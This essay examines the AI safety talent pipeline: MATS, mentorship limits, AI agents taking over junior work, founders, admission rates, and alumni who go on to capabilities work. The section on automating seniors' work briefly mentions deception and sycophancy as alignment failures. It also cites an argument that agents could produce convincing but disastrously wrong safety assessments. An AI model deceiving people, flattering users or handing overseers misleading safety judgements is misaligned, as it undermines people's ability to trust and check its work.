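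Employers disagreed about how long to observe a candidate. Some found three-month projects too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which they thought would let them assess four to five times as many people but mean less research got done. A month may show whether someone suits a particular team, but it gives little evidence of how that person would manage alone for a year.

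An organisation could combine them. A mentor who can supervise three people for 12 weeks has 36 person-weeks available. The mentor could instead supervise five people for four weeks (20 person-weeks) and keep the best two for another eight (16 person-weeks). The employer would see five candidates and still observe two of them for the full 12 weeks. But the other three would have to find other work after a month, and some might have left a job or moved city for the trial.

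Other proposals aimed to provide experience that short research projects seldom offer. AI companies often choose their own engineers, who already know the companies' systems, to build safety methods into their products. Fellows could prepare for such work by contributing to a large shared codebase. In policy, many technically able candidates did not understand how government works, so the interviewees recommended placements in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks.

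Prospects for newcomers look better in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which is based on answers from 38 leaders that year. Several leaders said that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI from a course or fellowship to get a job. The hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. But the leaders' encouragement did not extend to technical research, the subject of most of Teichman's interviews. The need for close supervision may be a much smaller obstacle outside technical research.

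### Managers who are not lead researchers

Ryan Kidd thinks people who are not outstanding researchers could relieve part of the shortage. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reported his view that research managers are hard to find. They need some knowledge of safety research, management experience and people skills, but most people drawn to the field would rather do research. Former project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. Kidd also saw a need for executives who had run teams of 30 or more.

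At MATS, research managers support fellows' projects, advise them on careers and introduce them to people other than their mentors. Suppose a senior researcher has 12 hours a week for supervision and each junior needs four. If a research manager takes over two of those four hours, the senior can supervise six juniors instead of three, and a field with 50 such seniors can support 300 juniors instead of 150. The gain is smaller if juniors mostly need advice on which experiment to run, because a research manager who used to be an executive coach cannot give it.

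Kidd took a similar route. After a physics PhD, Kidd found research less sociable than hoped, took part in the MATS pilot and then began running the program. In an interview with Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Kidd described Amplifiers as people who can read technical papers but don't do research for a living. Relatively few former MATS fellows had become Amplifiers.

Kidd also told Haimes that mentorship was still the main bottleneck in AI safety. But 275 people had applied to mentor in the next summer programme, and MATS had to reject about 80% of them. Kidd estimated that at least 100 of those rejected were good enough, and MATS has been passing the names of such applicants to other programmes.

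Mentoring someone through a ten-week fellowship takes much less work than employing them for years, especially when MATS provides the office and a research manager. Organisations can therefore lack supervisors for permanent staff while MATS has more mentors than it can use. The immediate limit on MATS must be something other than mentors, such as money, staff or space.

### Whether AI agents reduce the need for juniors

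AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help, now write code and run experiments, which is much of what a junior Iterator does. In late 2025, Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for this work within two to five years. They said senior engineers got far more out of AI tools because they could recognise badly designed code, which juniors often accepted and someone later had to rewrite. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

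That would be a marked change from 2024, when interviewees disagreed in their forecasts. When a reader asked how well the earlier report had held up, Teichman had not formally checked but thought the three types were still useful and that companies now wanted Iterators with exceptional research taste.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), Africa predicted that AI agents would take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. Humans would still have to turn vague worries into precise questions, for instance by defining deception clearly enough to test for it. Africa concluded that funders should stop paying for people who mainly carry out experiments, and should instead invest in senior researchers with good judgement.

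Agents have since made some progress. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern", but people had still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported newer OpenAI figures in November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

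Agents that need this much help take up senior researchers' attention that could go to juniors. They can also save that attention by answering juniors' questions. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests to colleagues for technical help, and one team has stopped holding advice sessions. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some also said that juniors came to them less often and that they had fewer chances to mentor. A senior engineer said the tools made juniors more productive and bolder in their choice of projects.

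If agents reduced the supervision each junior needs from four hours a week to three, a mentor with 12 hours could take four juniors instead of three. If one junior in ten still became a mentor, the number of places would grow by 40% a year. But if juniors who relied on agents developed less judgement, and only one in twenty became a mentor, growth would drop to 20%, as in the right-hand column of the table. People also need that judgement to check agents' work. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled a solution from its model Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only an experienced person would have caught.

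Senior researchers' work may also be automated. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on agents that developed training methods to correct alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The agents could measure their progress against benchmarks, which is not possible in all alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that much of this research consists of "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive. If so, the field will still need to train people who can check the agents' work.

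These studies cover tasks and working habits, not hiring, so a fall in demand for junior safety researchers remains a forecast. MATS is still expanding its intake, and in 2026 it added an autumn cohort as part of a move to three fellowships a year. Each fellow receives a monthly stipend of $5,000 and a monthly computing budget of $8,000.

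## Whether more founders and larger programmes would help

Ryan Kidd thinks AI safety needs more training programmes like MATS and more people to start them. Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025) that the field gives researchers and prolific writers too much status compared with founders and field-builders, so people who would be good at building organisations go elsewhere. Kidd wrote the post with ChatGPT, described it as a lot of "hot takes" with too little evidence, and declared an obvious conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder. Kidd also advises Halcyon Futures, one of the incubators (programmes that help people start organisations) that the post recommends.

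### How fast the field would have to grow

Kidd's main evidence was that, at MATS, applications were growing faster than placements. Applications from mentors were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year and applications from fellows even faster, but the number of researchers placed in AI safety work was growing by a factor of only 1.25. By May 2026, *AI safety undervalues founders* gave higher growth factors for applications, 2.2 for mentors and 1.8 for fellows, and the same 1.25 for placements. Kidd wanted the whole field to grow by a factor of 10 to 100 in eight years.

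If the field grew at the same rate as MATS placements, about 25% a year, it would be about six times as large after eight years (1.25⁸ ≈ 6.0). Growing tenfold in that time would take about 33% a year, and growing a hundredfold would take about 78%. At the MATS rate, the field would reach the tenfold goal in a little over ten years and the hundredfold goal in more than twenty.

Competition for places is rising quickly. If applications grow 80% a year and placements 25%, the number of applicants per placement grows 44% a year and triples in three years. Kidd concludes that training programmes and founders are the main constraints. But these figures would be the same if MATS were short of money or office space, or if employers could not take more of its fellows. New organisations also need senior people. When a researcher who supervises three juniors leaves to found an organisation, the field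 immediately loses three places, and it gains overall only once the new organisation can supervise more than three juniors.

A commenter argued that founders are also valuable because they are harder to replace than ordinary employees. When someone turns down a job, the employer usually hires the next-best candidate, who may do it nearly as well, but if a founder doesn't start an organisation, it and its jobs may never exist. This argument is weaker when several people are about to start similar organisations.

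Commenters disagreed about whether founding and operations work carry enough status. One field-builder knew several capable people who had left because the community treated operations staff as less important than researchers. The head of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought it natural for founders to do research when their organisation produces research, but admitted to doing more of it than was best for Redwood and to being influenced by status. A MATS mentor whom others in the discussion call Neel thought that founding an organisation already carried plenty of status. About 10% of MATS alumni had founded something, although Kidd had done little to encourage them beyond a short talk in each programme and an offer to chat.

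### The older worry about dilution

Kidd blames part of the shortage of founders on a fear of growth. According to Kidd, an influential memo in 2022 argued that "mass movement building" would dilute the quality of the field, and some grantmakers deliberately held back young organisations. (This is a different worry from that of Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, who opposes attempts to build a popular movement.)

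MATS once took concerns about fast growth more seriously. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, called three criticisms of fast-growing programmes "real and important": they produced more researchers than there were jobs, they encouraged people who would end up making AI more powerful, and they filled the field with naive or overly deferential views. On jobs, Kidd answered that alumni had already started three teams or organisations that were hiring, including Apollo Research. To discourage deference, MATS required each fellow to write a plan one month into the in-person phase, explaining which danger the project addressed and how it would help.

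To attract people who cared about AI risk, MATS advertised mainly within AI safety and effective altruist circles, paid much less than an industry internship and expected applicants to know the material from an introductory safety course. By November 2025 Kidd no longer really understood the concern about dilution. He thought later programmes and grantmakers could keep their standards high, forums could moderate poor posts, and funders could cut back if growth went wrong. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies had been growing two- to threefold a year.

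Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, thought more people should start organisations but found Kidd's arguments weak. Habryka expected rejected applicants to turn against the field because they would feel they deserved its resources. Some would learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, and others would press for lower standards, as Habryka believes has happened at elite universities. Both would make it harder for selectors to tell who was good.

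Kidd replied that MATS had raised its admissions bar in every programme for four years and had felt little pressure from the people it rejected. Another commenter noted that investment banks and consultancies also attract many applicants who are good at seeming impressive, yet these firms seem to manage. But such firms can find out fairly soon whether a recruit makes money, while an AI safety organisation may not know for years whether a recruit's research was useful.

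Another objection was that newcomers learn a field's knowledge and habits from people already in it, and this breaks down if too many arrive at once. Strict selection for MATS wouldn't prevent this in the local groups where people learn before applying.

### What the admission figures show

Habryka was astonished by the claim that the bar had risen. In Habryka's view, the typical fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and by the end of a programme half the fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival). Kidd disagreed, citing better mentor ratings, job placements and coding test scores. Fellows now spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, which Kidd considered an improvement.

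Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth programmes thought quality had declined slightly. The fourth had more very impressive people but more very incompetent ones too. In the eighth, a few people seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it.

Kidd also reported that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years. If that covers the same period, the number of places grew about 2.6 times, and the rate fell because applications grew faster. Habryka replied that a surge in applicants was the premise of the argument, since it brings in people who game the selection. Kidd agreed that the rates did not prove quality had risen.

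An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose 80 of 100 early applicants understand the arguments about AI risk, and the programme admits 33 people on coding ability alone. If coding ability is unrelated to this understanding, about 26 of the 33 will have it. Later, 2,000 people apply, of whom 200 understand the arguments, and the programme admits the best 86 coders, or 4.3% of applicants. These fellows are probably much better coders than the first group, but only about nine understand the arguments.

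MATS has since published mentors' ratings in *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026). The ratings average scores for skill in the subject, ability to carry out research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating out of 10 | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
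| 9 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

Kidd wrote before the ninth cohort began, and these ratings show neither a consistent rise over the three cohorts before it nor the decline that Habryka described. However, better research skills could hide a fall in safety knowledge, and the mentors and rating forms changed between cohorts. MATS saw no clear jump in quality, but said that holding quality steady while growing is an achievement.

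MATS offered places in its summer 2026 programme to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants, or 5.5%. A language model scored those who passed an initial screen. On the main experimental track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%, with no separate weight for understanding of AI risk. MATS asked about motivation in the first stage, and mentors could test understanding when making the final choice. But Kidd acknowledged that more and more mentors cared mainly about carrying out research, and called this "a feature, not a bug". Habryka suspected that ratings had risen because these mentors were getting the machine learning skills they wanted.

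Even mentors who want deeper thinking may struggle to get it. One mentor saw mostly shallow projects at a recent MATS poster session, and argued that easily recognised results help a fellow's career most and that three months is too short for much else. This mentor had begun choosing fellows who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking. Kidd expects knowledge of strategy to become more valuable again as AI takes over experiments.

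### Whether new organisations would do useful work

Jeremy, another critic in the discussion, thought that people who train or recruit others easily overestimate their influence, because the recruits drift from the important problems to easier ones. Jeremy accused MATS of dropping nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd replied that Jeremy was referring to two mentors, both of whom did important research, and that a committee of experts had advised on the decision. Jeremy later called the accusation low-effort and praised MATS as unusually well run, but still held Kidd responsible for the choice despite the committee's advice.

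The same drift could affect founders. An ordinary company goes bankrupt if nobody wants its product, but an AI safety non-profit can survive as long as funders like its work. Habryka expected many young founders to end up building simulated training tasks that AI companies buy to make their models more capable. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups with roots in AI safety, against about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. Habryka replied that this business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within one or two years.

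Others questioned whether founders were choosing neglected problems. One commenter saw little point in a fifth company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and doubted that anyone would find a neglected problem by asking funders and incubators what was missing. Kidd counted only three or four sizeable testing organisations and thought there was room for more, because new ones could specialise in areas such as biological or cyber risks.

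Neel worried about inexperienced founders because a junior employee has a mentor, while a founder must constantly make hard decisions alone and may not learn for a long time which ones were wrong. Neel could hardly think of a successful AI safety organisation without at least one experienced and competent co-founder, and did not want to encourage junior people to found organisations. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organisations, but thought people could learn field-building, advocacy or product development on the job. Kidd pointed out that Neel had little mentoring experience when MATS first made contact, and had since become one of the field's most effective mentors. That was a good bet, but betting on a new founder is riskier, because a bad founder can waste several people's work for years, whereas a new mentor who does badly affects a few fellows.

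Kidd also accepted that many start-ups would fail, as they do in any healthy start-up scene. A commenter, Cleo, replied that AI safety cannot treat failure as investors do, because an investor can lose only the stake. Suppose a funder backs ten organisations. Eight achieve nothing, one does 20 units of good and one does 20 units of harm. An investor who earned 20 times the stake on the successful one would double the money overall, but the funder's net effect is zero. Kidd thought such harm unlikely, because so many people are already working to advance AI that a small organisation can add little to their efforts.

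### Recruits who make AI more capable

A programme can also do harm through the people it recruits. A recruiter may change someone's career in one conversation, but has little idea what that person will go on to do. Adam Scholl spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping to recruit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at workshops on AI risk. The person Scholl most clearly influenced was a participant who became interested in AI safety, left a job outside machine learning a few months later, and went to OpenAI to work on capabilities, meaning research that makes AI more powerful. Scholl still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

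Kidd estimated that about 2% of MATS alumni worked on capabilities at the leading AI companies. An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, found that three of the alumni who had finished the full programme before the winter of 2023–24 worked on capabilities. About 80% of alumni worked in AI safety, and 27% of those, or 22% of all alumni, did so at for-profit companies. Scholl said the 27% figure would be very alarming to someone in Kidd's position.

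How much these numbers matter depends mostly on what one thinks of safety work inside companies. If all of it is useful, 80 of every 100 alumni do good and two do harm, and each of the two would have to do 40 times as much harm as a safety researcher does good to cancel out the benefit. If it is as harmful as capabilities work, 58 do good and 24 do harm, and each of the 24 would have to do only 2.4 times as much harm. Habryka leans towards this second view of the largest companies, because their safety staff come under pressure to understate the danger. In 2023 Kidd guessed that one more safety researcher would make up for 5 to 10 more capabilities researchers, since much capabilities work was pointless and safety had more easy gains left. If he was right, MATS does more good than harm in both cases.

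However, the calculation treats every fellow's career as a result of MATS. Kidd argued in 2023 that most fellows would have gone into machine learning anyway, which makes the programme less responsible for those in capabilities work. By the same reasoning, it deserves less credit for fellows who were already heading for safety research.

MATS's latest public total, in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, is 446 fellows over four years, with about 80% of alumni working in AI safety or security. Its most recent published alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the results probably overstate the programme's benefits. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Much of the benefit therefore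 seems to come from making alumni easier to hire. If the number of jobs is fixed, some of those hires would displace other applicants.

### A pipeline built for researchers

Three months before Kidd's post, Clay (2025) made a related complaint in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships for people entering AI safety, but knew of only three for people who did not want to be researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. Many people now in policy, advocacy and management therefore entered the field by being outstanding at research, which may be only their second-best skill.

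Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fellowship that admits the 50 best researchers. If skill at research is unrelated to skill at advocacy, each of the ten best advocates has only a 5% chance of being admitted. The fellowship will miss fewer of them if the same people tend to be good at both.

Clay thought the advantage continued after the fellowship. A researcher who has been through MATS and later becomes a manager has already shown commitment to AI safety, while a manager from a technology company has to show it some other way. A commenter who had hired many people would still tend to prefer the researcher, because management is easier to teach than the technical understanding needed to set priorities. Another commenter had taught mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruist organisation, and all of them dropped out. These are good reasons to choose technical people to lead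 technical teams, but they do not apply to fundraising or public communication.

As another commenter observed, training people for operations is riskier than training them for research, because a beginner's mistakes in operations can damage the whole organisation, while a failed research project usually wastes only some of a mentor's time.

By spring 2026 the imbalance was still large. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring and training, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships that year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The review found another 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance, which probably graduate a few hundred people a year. Some programmes of both kinds left places empty, which suggests they found too few applicants they considered good enough.

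Vacancies for generalists, who run operations or field-building programmes, often attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but someone who runs a fellowship needs to know the field well. For senior posts, employers mostly find people who have too little of either experience or commitment. An unfilled generalist post can keep an organisation from hiring more researchers, just as a missing research manager can.

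New programmes, including field-building tracks at MATS and the Astra Fellowship, have begun to address the gap. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* suggests that some people in technical or policy jobs might do more good by helping others enter the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only anecdotal evidence on whether the field is especially short of founders, but judged that the general scarcity of senior people probably extends to leaders.
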